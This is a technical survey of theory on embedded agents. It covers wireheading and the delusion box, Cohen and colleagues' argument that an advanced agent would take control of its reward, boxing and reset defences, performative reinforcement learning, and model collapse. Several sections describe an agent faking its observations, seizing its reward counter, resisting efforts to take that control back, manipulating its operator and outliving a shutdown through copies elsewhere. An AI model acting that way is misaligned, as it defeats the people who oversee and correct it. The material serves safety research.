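An agent with a goal to reach will use the box at a much lower P. Ring and Orseau assume that the value of reaching the goal halves with each step of delay. If reaching it takes ten steps, but three faked observations would look the same, the agent will use the box once P exceeds 2^(3−10), or about 0.8%. An agent that tries to predict its observations will also use the box, to make them easy to predict. But an agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to keep using the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

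In this version, the agent's program is safe outside the world. Even a perfect boundary around the program doesn't protect the reward, because the box is part of the environment.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program too. An agent with a working delusion box already gets the maximum reward at every step, and can lose it only if something changes its program. They argue that, in a simplified case, its best policy is the same as that of an agent that cares only about its own survival. Because it only needs to falsify the reward, it can still see the real world clearly, unlike a drugged human, and use what it sees to protect itself.

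In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) defends basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world as a way to avoid such self-delusion. This approach requires an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems anyway. For example, it may mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while drying its hair. That is fair, but an embedded agent's model will always be wrong somewhere. Hibbard's design needs the model to be right about the things people care about and about how the agent's own sensors can mislead it.

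### Whether an advanced agent would take control of its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that learns its goal from rewards can't distinguish the reward signal from what the signal represents. Suppose an operator rates her satisfaction with an agent's work by typing a score into a computer every evening. The agent could conclude that its rewards depend on her satisfaction or that they depend on the number in the computer's memory, and both explanations fit what happens on every normal day.

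The agent can find out which explanation is right by changing the number itself. If it succeeds, its reward changes with the number, which shows that the second explanation is correct. No observation could have refuted that explanation, because the number is what the agent receives as reward. The agent then gains by controlling the number and preventing anyone from taking that control away.

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* defends the six assumptions behind this argument:

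| Assumption | Where it may fail | Cohen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person | A system can earn reward without trying to, as a chess program can by trying to win | An agent that has to master unfamiliar games must work out what produces the score |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them | Designers can make it pessimistic about uncertain options, or keep it close to imitating people | Imitation becomes much less useful once systems surpass people |
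| It isn't strongly biased against the idea that its goal concerns the physical source of its reward | If an agent has seen only chessboards, "the world is a chess game" is a far simpler hypothesis | Most useful agents will deal with the real world, often starting from pretrained models of it |
| Testing that idea costs little | A short-sighted agent gains too little from the test, and one that has stopped learning can't use the result | Many developers will want long-term planning and continued learning |
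| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | Physical isolation might support such an argument | Few developers will isolate their systems unless a law requires it |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible | AI may never become that capable | The argument concerns only systems that do |

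The first assumption is the most disputed. Turner objected that reward shapes a system without necessarily becoming its goal. Cohen replies that an agent placed in a new video game has to treat the score as evidence of success and then pursue whatever raises it, which amounts to trying to get reward. This shows that a capable agent can use reward as information, but it's less clear that the agent would value a score it had typed in itself. People also learn new games from the score, and most of them have no wish to change the score themselves. Cohen attributes this to innate human drives that didn't come from reward, which an agent trained only on reward would lack. Many current systems fall between these two cases because they learn from human text before they receive any reward.

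The fourth assumption depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 a day, controlling the reward number would earn 1, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that control would work. Testing this means giving up one day's reward from work. Over 1,000 days the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × 999, or about 2, so the test is worthwhile. Over ten days the expected gain is only 0.018, so the agent does better by working. A short planning horizon therefore protects against this behavior, but it also prevents the agent from making long-term plans.

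The fifth assumption looks weak as a general rule. Nobody can prove that a calculator couldn't escape from a locked drawer, but that doesn't make an escape probable. The rule is more plausible for an agent with access to the internet and to people, and Cohen applies it only to agents with many possible actions.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to interfere with its reward, and the last two give it the ability. Cohen concludes that such an agent would kill everyone. This conclusion also requires the agent to gain by taking resources people need, for instance to guard its reward against ever smaller risks. If developers ignore the problem, Cohen personally estimates at most a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced system will happen to violate at least one assumption. Someone who doubts the first assumption will put the chance much higher.

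### Theories that put the agent inside

One way to handle self-reference is with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. This resembles the stable mixtures that solved the problem of jumping responses in retraining. An AIXI-like agent with such an oracle can consider worlds that contain other agents of its own kind, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

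*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a more direct change, called joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only the world's responses. Joint AIXI treats actions and responses as a single sequence and predicts both, so its own actions become evidence about what kind of world it is in.

Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, and Wyeth and Hutter proved that it can fail. In their example, the environment returns each action as the reward, so action 0 earns 0 and action 1 earns 1. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never learns it. In those cases, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero.

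They also found a partial repair, which is to rescale Joint AIXI's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. Without rescaling, they can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs the agent considers stop producing output. With it, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic, computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open question. Both results concern prediction under the worst possible actions, which Joint AIXI might never choose, and nobody has shown how well it would choose its actions.

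In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself, how it learns and any other agents. If one of these hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even if the rest of the world keeps changing in response to the agent. This guarantee requires a true hypothesis rather than the independence assumption. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this requirement for a very broad class of universes.

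An agent that predicts itself can also use its own choice to predict similar agents. Suppose two copies of an AI system each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, cooperating averages 3p points and defecting averages p + 5(1 − p). Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. In standard game theory, defecting is better whatever p is, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

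Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a true hypothesis, their agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, a hospital that never gives a treatment because it wrongly believes the treatment is useless could be in such an equilibrium.

The agents in both theories have unlimited computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a finite agent inside an unlimited world. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite pattern of cells, and the grid's rules carry out its computations.

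They prove that the usual model of an agent facing a partially observable MDP is correct only when the cells that can affect the agent's internal state over some number of steps are exactly its input cells. Suppose the internal state fills a square of 100 by 100 cells. The 404 cells surrounding the square can affect it in the next step. If the designers count only ten of them as sensors, the model omits the other 394, which can also change the agent's memory.

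An agent's capacity limits what it can do even when a proper boundary separates it from its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues study agents that seek behaviour that is complex but predictable from their own past experience, and show that such an agent does worse at this if it stops learning. But this is a special aim, and their theory doesn't establish how well a finite agent could do an ordinary job or whether its reward would be safe.

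### Boundaries that engineers can build

Engineers can reply that they don't need a perfect separation. A chess program is part of the physical world too, but it can only output legal moves, and nobody expects it to rewrite the rules. Developers can run an agent on separate hardware, deny it access to the scoring program and restore the machine to its original state after every task. These measures may be enough for engineers, but they don't provide the general theory of agents that Demski and Garrabrant want.

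The condition that Lewandowski and colleagues found is a good test for one half of such a boundary: nothing should reach the agent's program or memory except through its inputs. The other half is that, until the agent's reward is decided, its outputs must not be able to change how the reward is calculated. A scoring program on another computer may meet this second requirement if it only compares the agent's answer with a stored number, but not if it runs code that the agent wrote and that code can change the scoring program's files.

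Cohen proposes a boxed, short-sighted AI to close the remaining gap, which is the human who gives the reward. The agent and its operator stay in a sealed room for an episode, and opening the room ends the episode. The agent maximizes only the rewards within the episode, so nothing that happens outside afterwards can increase them. It could still manipulate the operator, who is in the room with it.

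A reset undoes only the changes that stay inside the boundary. If each episode has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving something behind on another computer, the chance of at least one leak in 10,000 episodes is about 63%. As Cohen notes, switching an agent off doesn't help if it has already started a second program elsewhere. A reset also doesn't erase records that the developers keep on purpose. If they train the next model on what happened after people used the last one's answers, they carry the last model's effects into the next one's training.

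An agent is most plausibly separate from its environment when its task fits in a small artificial world. AlphaTensor, for example, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, and people can check its answers without letting it act on anything else. A video site can't seal off its recommender like this, because the recommender is useful only if it affects what visitors watch.

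## Whether reinforcement learning guarantees hold when the policy changes the rules

The theorems about retraining concern a learner that makes one prediction per example. A reinforcement learning agent makes a series of decisions, and deploying its policy may also change the rules that determine their results. Whether retraining still converges then depends on how strongly those rules respond to the policy and on how stability is defined.

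### Retraining with a policy-dependent environment

In the model of Mandal and colleagues, each deployed policy produces its own Markov decision process. Let V(π′; π) be the expected total reward of policy π′ in the environment that deploying π produces, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γᵏ for a discount factor γ below 1. Policy π is performatively stable if no policy π′ has V(π′; π) higher than V(π; π). It is performatively optimal if no π′ has V(π′; π′) higher than V(π; π).

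A stable policy and an optimal policy can differ even with one state and two actions. Suppose an agent takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise, where a earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and b earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. Whenever θ is above zero, b earns more, so the only stable policy is to take b every time, which earns 0.5 per step. An agent with θ = 0.25 earns 0.525 per step on average, because taking a some of the time raises the reward for b.

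The convergence theorem describes a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. After each deployment, the developer chooses the d that maximises

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²,

using the rewards and transitions that the last policy produced. The penalty λ does the job that the curvature of the loss did in prediction. But a change in the transitions also changes which occupancy measures are possible, so the earlier proof doesn't carry over. Mandal and colleagues work instead with the dual problem, an equivalent optimisation whose set of allowed solutions stays the same.

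Suppose that moving the occupancy measure by one unit changes the rewards by at most ε_r and the transitions by at most ε_p. With S states, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

This condition is demanding. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, λ has to exceed about 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty that large leaves the reward with almost no effect on the policy. For λ = 1 to be enough, the sensitivities would have to be below about five billionths.

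The constants are probably pessimistic. Mandal and colleagues ran retraining in a grid world where one agent steers towards a goal and others can overrule it but lose reward by doing so. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the other agents responded smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when they responded very sharply. The paper also bounds how far the result is from stability for the original, unpenalised reward. That bound goes to zero as the sensitivities do, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million at γ = 0.9.

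Developers also see the new environment only through the deployed policy's actions. The finite-data version of the theorem therefore assumes that the deployed policy takes, often enough, the actions that the best policy for the new environment would take. A hospital that never gives a treatment violates this assumption if the best policy would sometimes give it.

### Rules that change gradually

Viewers who have stopped trusting a site won't trust it again as soon as it changes its policy. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this delay by making each round's environment depend on both the deployed policy and the previous environment. Their main condition is that if the same policy runs in two different environments, the difference between them shrinks every round to at most a fraction c of its previous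 size, with c below 1. The effect of the starting environment therefore fades, and the environment under a constant policy approaches a limit. A policy is stable if it is the best one for the limit it produces.

Retraining in every round still converges if the penalty is large enough, and the required penalty grows in proportion to 1/(1 − c). Convergence also takes longer as c approaches 1. In the bound, getting 100 times closer to the stable policy takes 16 rounds when c is 0.5, 90 when it is 0.9 and 919 when it is 0.99.

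Developers can instead leave each policy in place for several rounds before retraining, to give the environment time to adjust. This requires fewer retrainings and, if the policy has little influence, a smaller penalty. Rank and colleagues' own method also delays retraining, but it trains on the data from all of those rounds together, and it converged fastest in their simulations. None of these results covers changes that never fade, because c is 1 for those changes.

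### Policies that take their own influence into account

Retraining can't find the better policy in the two-action example because it treats the current rewards as fixed. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time. Like the slope-following methods for prediction, the method deploys small variations of the current policy and compares the results.

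Improving a policy step by step may lead to one that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Chen and Huang prove that this can't happen if three conditions hold. The transitions and rewards must change smoothly with the policy. Every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum probability, including states the designers would rather avoid. And the objective must include a bonus for acting randomly that outweighs the policy's influence on the environment. If the transitions respond too strongly to the policy, no bonus is large enough, because a larger bonus also magnifies the effect of changes in the transitions.

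The number of policy evaluations needed grows with the fourth power of one over the error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 evaluations and an error of 0.01 takes 100 million. The environment must respond to a new policy in each evaluation, so the method suits a simulator much better than a site with real visitors. The policy it finds is also optimal only for the reward plus the bonus, so it acts more randomly than the reward alone would justify.

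### What a regret guarantee leaves out

Regret guarantees need no limit on sensitivity, but their meaning depends on the comparison. Suppose a site shows either ordinary content or clickbait in each round, and its earnings also depend on what it showed in the round before:

| Shown in the previous round | Ordinary content now earns | Clickbait now earns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | 0.6 | 0.7 |
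| Clickbait | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A site that always shows clickbait earns 0.3 a round once it has started. External regret compares this with what another fixed choice would have earned given the same past. After clickbait, ordinary content would have earned only 0.2, so the site has no external regret. Yet a site that always showed ordinary content would earn 0.6 a round. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) defined policy regret, which compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed choice would have earned if the learner had made it from the start, including the environment's reactions. The clickbait site's policy regret is about 0.3 a round, or about 300 after 1,000 rounds.

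No site can do well on both measures here. Whatever the site showed before, clickbait earns 0.1 more than ordinary content in the current round, so every round of ordinary content adds 0.1 to the external regret against clickbait. An algorithm with no external regret must therefore show clickbait almost all the time, and its earnings fall to 0.3. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that the two goals can conflict like this. They also found that the goals are compatible when the environment is another player in a game and both players use no-regret algorithms whose choices hardly depend on the opponent's last few moves. Neither player then has much regret, even counting the opponent's reactions to its recent moves. This may be reassuring for two trading programs, but nobody has shown that viewers behave like such an algorithm.

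Low policy regret is impossible to guarantee if the environment can remember everything. In the 2012 proof, a learner picks some action y in the first round with probability p. The environment imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss is then p in every round after the first, while always taking a different action would have incurred no loss. With two actions, the learner picks at least one of them first with probability ½ or more, so if the environment penalizes that one, the average policy regret is about ½ per round or more. The external regret is zero, because nothing the learner does after the first round affects its loss. No algorithm can avoid this by learning, because the only mistake it could learn from happens in the first round and can't be undone.

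Stronger guarantees are possible if the environment's response depends only on the last m actions. Arora and colleagues make an ordinary bandit algorithm repeat each choice for a batch of more than m rounds and learn only from the batch's average result. After the first m rounds of a batch, the last m actions are all the same, so the environment responds as if the learner had always taken that action.

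In batches of ten rounds, a site that switches from clickbait to ordinary content earns 0.2 in the first round and 0.6 in each of the other nine, an average of 0.56. A site that switches the other way earns 0.7 in the first round and 0.3 in each of the others, an average of 0.34. The algorithm therefore rates ordinary content higher, which it never did in single rounds.

Learning in batches is slower. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds instead of √T, or roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000 after a million rounds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues note that later work proved no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate. Each batch also has to last longer than the environment's memory of past actions. If viewers take a year to forgive a site for its clickbait, the site needs more than a year for each trial.

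### Stability one decision at a time

In prediction, Farina and Perdomo obtained stable mixtures without limiting how strongly or abruptly the data respond. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether mixtures of policies can also be stable without such a limit. The developer draws a policy from the mixture at the start of each episode, and the environment reacts to that policy.

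A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would earn more in the environments that the mixture produces. Its global gap is

max_π′ E[V(π′; π)] − E[V(π; π)],

where the averages are over the policies π in the mixture. Local stability asks for less. For each state, the local gap measures how much the agent could gain by choosing differently there and then going back to the deployed policy. It weights this gain by how often the deployed policy reaches the state, and adds up the results. It therefore ignores the fact that a policy that acts differently early on may also reach different states later.

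Mandal proves that the local gap goes to zero for any environment, even one that responds in jumps. In each state, the algorithm gradually shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated value, and it shifts faster in states that the deployed policy visits often. After T deployments, an equal mixture of all the policies has a local gap of at most

√(S ln A / 2T) / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, a guaranteed gap of 0.1, or 1% of the highest possible total reward, takes about 3.5 million deployments.

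Global stability is sometimes impossible. Mandal's example is the survival chain, which the AI model Fable 5 generated. In a simple version, an agent has to pass two gates, going left or right at each. In world A, left is safe at both gates and right is fatal. In world B, the reverse is true. An agent that passes both gates earns a reward of 1 at every step afterwards, and one that fails earns nothing. The environment always becomes the world in which the deployed policy is less likely to survive.

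Suppose the agent goes left with probability y₁ at the first gate and y₂ at the second. It survives with probability y₁y₂ in world A and (1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) in world B. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most ¼. No deployed policy survives more than a quarter of the time, so no mixture of deployed policies does either.

We can compare any mixture with two fixed policies, always left and always right. In each world, one of them always survives and the other always fails, so their survival rates average ½ whichever worlds the mixture produces. The better one therefore survives at least half the time in those worlds, and every mixture falls at least 25 percentage points short of it.

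Some mixtures are nevertheless almost locally stable. Let one policy go left 51% of the time at each gate and another 49%, and mix them equally. The environment responds to the first with world B and to the second with world A, so the agent meets each world half the time. Rounding both policies to a fair coin, the possible changes have these effects:

| Change to the policy | Survival in world A | Survival in world B | Average |
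|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always left at the first gate | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always left at the second gate | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always left at both gates | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Neither change helps by itself, but the two together double the agent's chances. The local gap measures each gate separately, so it doesn't capture this combined effect. It approaches zero as the two policies approach 50%, while the global gap stays large. With only one gate, there are no changes to combine, so the two gaps are equal. This is why the problem doesn't arise in prediction.

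The example also works when wrong turns are less dangerous. If there are ten gates and a wrong turn is fatal 10% of the time, no deployed policy survives more than about 60% of the time, while the better of the two fixed policies survives at least 67% of the time in the worlds the mixture produces.

However, if a developer deployed "always left", the environment would become world B and the agent would never survive. Tossing a coin at each gate is performatively optimal here, so no other policy would do better once deployed. But because this mixture is unstable, a developer who retrains on its data will always find a policy that looks much better.

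The result also holds only if agents can't remember what they did, as Mandal's policies depend only on the current state. An agent with a memory could toss a coin at the first gate and make the same choice at the second, which gives it a 50% chance in either world. An equal mixture of two such policies, one leaning slightly left and the other slightly right, brings the global gap as close to zero as desired.

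### How much instability remains

Mixtures can be nearly globally stable if deployment changes the transitions only a little. Mandal assumes that, for every policy, state and action, the transition probabilities differ from some fixed reference by at most ε_P in total. Within this range they may jump, and the rewards may change in any way. An algorithm like the previous one, but without the weighting by visits, then has a global gap that falls, as deployments accumulate, to at most

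γε_P / (1 − γ)³.

Mandal also proves a lower bound of γε_P / (8(1 − γ)) for learners that see only the results of the policies they deploy. The proof uses an example in which an agent chooses once among at least 20 actions. All but one of them succeed half the time, and a learner with too little data can't find the exception. That action succeeds slightly more often than the others when the policy takes it less than half the time, and slightly less often otherwise.

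Both bounds are proportional to ε_P, but the upper bound is larger by a factor of 8/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That factor is 800 at γ = 0.9 and 80,000 at γ = 0.99. With ε_P = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the upper bound is 9 and the lower bound is about 0.011. Since the total reward can't exceed 10, the upper bound guarantees very little even though deployment hardly changes the transitions.

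Mandal calls the remaining gap unavoidable, but the lower bound applies only to learners with at most K/(24ε_P²) runs, where K is the number of actions. With 20 actions and ε_P = 0.01, that is about 8,300 runs. The hidden-action example involves a single decision, so local and global stability are the same there, and enough additional data would close the gap. For learners with unlimited data, the survival chain still gives a lower bound, but it shrinks with the square of ε_P, so it is much less clear how large the gap has to be for them.

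Several learning agents can cause the same problem even when the rules stay fixed. In another version of the survival chain, a second player decides which side is safe. The transition function is fixed, so ε_P is zero, yet a mixture can have a local gap of zero and a large global gap. Mandal recovers approximate global stability for potential games, in which a single function tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy, provided that this function varies smoothly with deployment.

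### Rules that change arbitrarily

In a separate line of research, an adversary chooses new transitions in every episode, whether or not they depend on the agent's policy. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) showed in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* that regret can then grow as slowly as √T. The result assumes that the learner sees the full transition and loss functions after each round, and that the effect of its starting state fades quickly under every policy. The algorithm is efficient only if its regret is measured against a fairly small set of policies.

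Without such conditions, low regret is harder to achieve. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, cite two hardness results. The first, by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, shows that keeping regret below linear growth is computationally hard even with full information. The second, by Tian and colleagues, applies to learners that see only the losses they incur. In episodes of L steps, their worst-case regret is at least on the order of the smaller of T and √(2^L · T).

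Jin and colleagues' own algorithm has a regret bound of about √T + C over T episodes, where C sums how far each episode's transitions are from a single reference. If the deviation is 0.01 per episode, then after a million episodes √T is 1,000 but C is 10,000, and the bound on average regret stays at about 0.01 however long the agent learns. Like Mandal's upper bound, this guarantee is useful only when the rules barely change.

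Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, then proved that regret can grow more slowly than T even if the transitions change completely from one episode to the next. This sounds like a contradiction, since Jin and colleagues describe the earlier results as making no-regret learning impossible. The new bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

√((S·A)^K · T),

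where K is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states per step and A the number of actions. For a fixed K, this grows as √T, so the average regret goes to zero. But K is an exponent, just as L is in the earlier lower bound. The hardness result rules out learning without a cost that is exponential in the length of the episode, and Wang and colleagues' algorithm pays that cost. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid it.

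The lower bound shows that regret can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, T, until T exceeds about 4(S·A)^K log T, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and K the number of steps per episode. With two states and two actions, this takes about 1,900 episodes if each has three steps, and about 76 million if each has ten. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, it takes more than a quadrillion. The computational hardness result still applies, because the algorithm has to keep track of every possible sequence of states and actions.

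Memory matters here, as it does in the survival chain. Early events in an episode can reveal which transitions the adversary has chosen, so the best fixed policy may have to depend on the whole history. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 0.4, while one that also uses the episode's history has an average loss of zero.

This guarantee doesn't cover an environment's reactions to the policy. The adversary knows the learner's algorithm but fixes the transitions in advance, and the regret compares policies under those same transitions. A site that always showed clickbait could therefore have zero regret in this sense and still earn half of what ordinary content would have earned.

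## Whether text written by models harms the models trained on it

Developers train new language models partly on web pages that earlier models helped to write. To measure how common such pages are, Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of the pages with enough text to judge contained text that a model had written or edited.

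Detectors of AI text make mistakes, so the share of pages they flag isn't the true share. If a detector catches 80% of the pages with AI text, wrongly flags 5% of the others, and flags 23% of all pages, the true share is (23 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 24%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false alarm rate using pages from before 2022, when very little of the web was AI text, and the miss rate using texts of known origin. After this correction, the 95% range for the share of pages with AI text in August 2026 is 22.9% to 24.4%.

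The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 11.6% on the most central sites, which many other well-connected sites link to, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. On the least central sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, it was 27.5%. It was 32.8% on pages in English only, 17.0% on pages without any English, and 5.8% on .gov sites. Developers who favour central sites therefore collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

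These are shares of all pages, old and new, so the share among new pages is probably higher. Suppose the overall share was 16% a year ago and new pages have since replaced a randomly chosen third of the web. The overall share would reach 24% only if 40% of the new pages contained AI text.

### How repeated refitting loses information

Researchers use "model collapse" for several kinds of deterioration in generative models that train repeatedly on model-written data. The easiest kind to calculate is a loss of variety, which can be illustrated with a Gaussian, the bell curve described by a mean and a variance. Someone draws 100 numbers from the curve and fits a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. They then discard the numbers, draw 100 from the new curve and fit again.

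The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. It tends to be too small because the numbers are, on average, slightly closer to their own mean than to the true mean. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that for a sample of n, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, to 37% of the original after 100 generations. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up.

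Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The expected variance then stays the same, but the variety still disappears. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, proved this for the similar case in which the mean is known and the variance estimate is unbiased. The chance that the variance is below any given positive level approaches 100%. Random rises and falls multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. The average variance stays the same only because a few runs end up with an enormous variance.

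The mean drifts as well. With a variance of 1 and samples of 100, each generation adds 0.01 to the expected squared error of the mean, so after 100 generations the mean is typically about one standard deviation from where it started. Xu and colleagues show that larger samples can stop this drift, but the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations. If it grows as 100, 200, 300 and so on, the error still increases slowly without limit. The error never exceeds 0.017 if the sample size grows as 100, 400, 900 and so on, but the hundredth generation then needs a million numbers. Estimators with a large bias need even faster growth.

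Losing all variety would take an extremely long time with datasets as large as the web. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider a simple model that only copies the frequencies in its training data. The expected number of generations before only one outcome remains is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. Taken literally, this means developers could train trillions of models before that happened.

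Rare material can disappear much sooner. If a model writes a certain fact once per training set on average, there is a 37% chance that the next set doesn't contain it. A model trained only on that set can't recover the fact. The size of the set affects which facts are this rare, but not the 37% chance of losing each one.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the early experiments, researchers mostly threw away the old data, as in the Gaussian example. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on its own output. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Later models also wrote things the original model would never have produced. *Nature* published a version of this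 work in 2024, and newspapers compared training on AI text to inbreeding.

Image models can also deteriorate by starting to copy their training images. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained an image generator on 32,768 small photographs and each later generator only on its predecessor's images. The first generators produced new images, but after several rounds, later ones could only copy images from their training sets. By then, the training images formed tight clusters, which made them easier to memorise. Training on a more varied subset of images slowed the change.

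In practice, the web's existing text remains available after a model is trained. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each model's output to it in a 2024 study, the loss stopped growing. The Gaussian example shows why. If every generation adds 100 numbers to the pool, the tenth batch makes up a tenth of it. Its random error therefore moves the mean a tenth as far as it would alone, and adds a hundredth as much to the expected squared error. The total expected squared error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, times the first model's, even if no one adds more human-written numbers. When each batch replaces the last, the error after 100 generations is 100 times the first model's.

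However, a developer may be unable to train on everything. If each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of the growing pool, the loss also appears to level off in experiments, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no proof that it must.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers sometimes disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues trained a face-image generator on a growing mix of real and synthetic pictures. Its error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

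Schaeffer and colleagues went through 28 papers and found eight definitions. They also forecast what will happen to large models if developers keep improving their data and adding synthetic text to human text:

| What counts as collapse | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Loss on real data rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
| Loss on real data is at all higher than with real data alone | No separate forecast |
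| Loss on real data grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variance shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| The relation between the amount of data and performance changes | May happen |
| Distinct kinds of data disappear or blur together | Some loss, of unknown size and speed |
| Rare data disappear | Some loss, of unknown size and speed |
| Models produce things that real data never contain | No separate forecast |

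The definitions can differ even within one proof. Shumailov and colleagues introduced collapse as a loss of rare data followed by a blurring of different kinds of data. They also proved that the error of a repeatedly refitted Gaussian grows without limit, but that error grows because the mean drifts, not because rare values disappear.

A developer who tracks only the average loss could miss that a model has become much worse on rare kinds of text. Suppose 1% of the text is in a rare dialect, and the model's loss on it doubles from 3 to 6 while its loss on everything else falls from 2 to 1.9. The average loss still improves, from 2.01 to 1.94. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the people harmed in such cases often belong to already disadvantaged groups.

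### How much fresh human data is enough

Fresh human data are newly gathered data that no model wrote. Hardt treats them as a stable signal and asks when they pull a series of models back towards human writing. He assumes so much data that sampling error disappears, so each model exactly reproduces the mix on which it trained. If a share s of the mix is fresh human text and the previous model wrote the rest, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by the factor 1 − s. After several rounds, the fraction of the gap that remains is

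(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃) …

As long as no share is 100%, this product goes to zero if and only if the sum s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … is infinite. The gap can therefore close even if the shares shrink, provided they don't shrink too quickly. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the gap remains after 99 rounds. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, more than half of it remains after any number of rounds.

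The same condition applies when developers keep all their old data, except that each share is then the fresh text as a fraction of the whole pool. As the pool grows, the same amount of new text changes it less. If each round adds the same amount of text and a fraction f of it is fresh, the gap after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−f), so halving it takes 2^(1/f) times as many rounds. A gap reached in round 10 halves by round 40 if half the new text is fresh, but only around round 10,000 if a tenth is.

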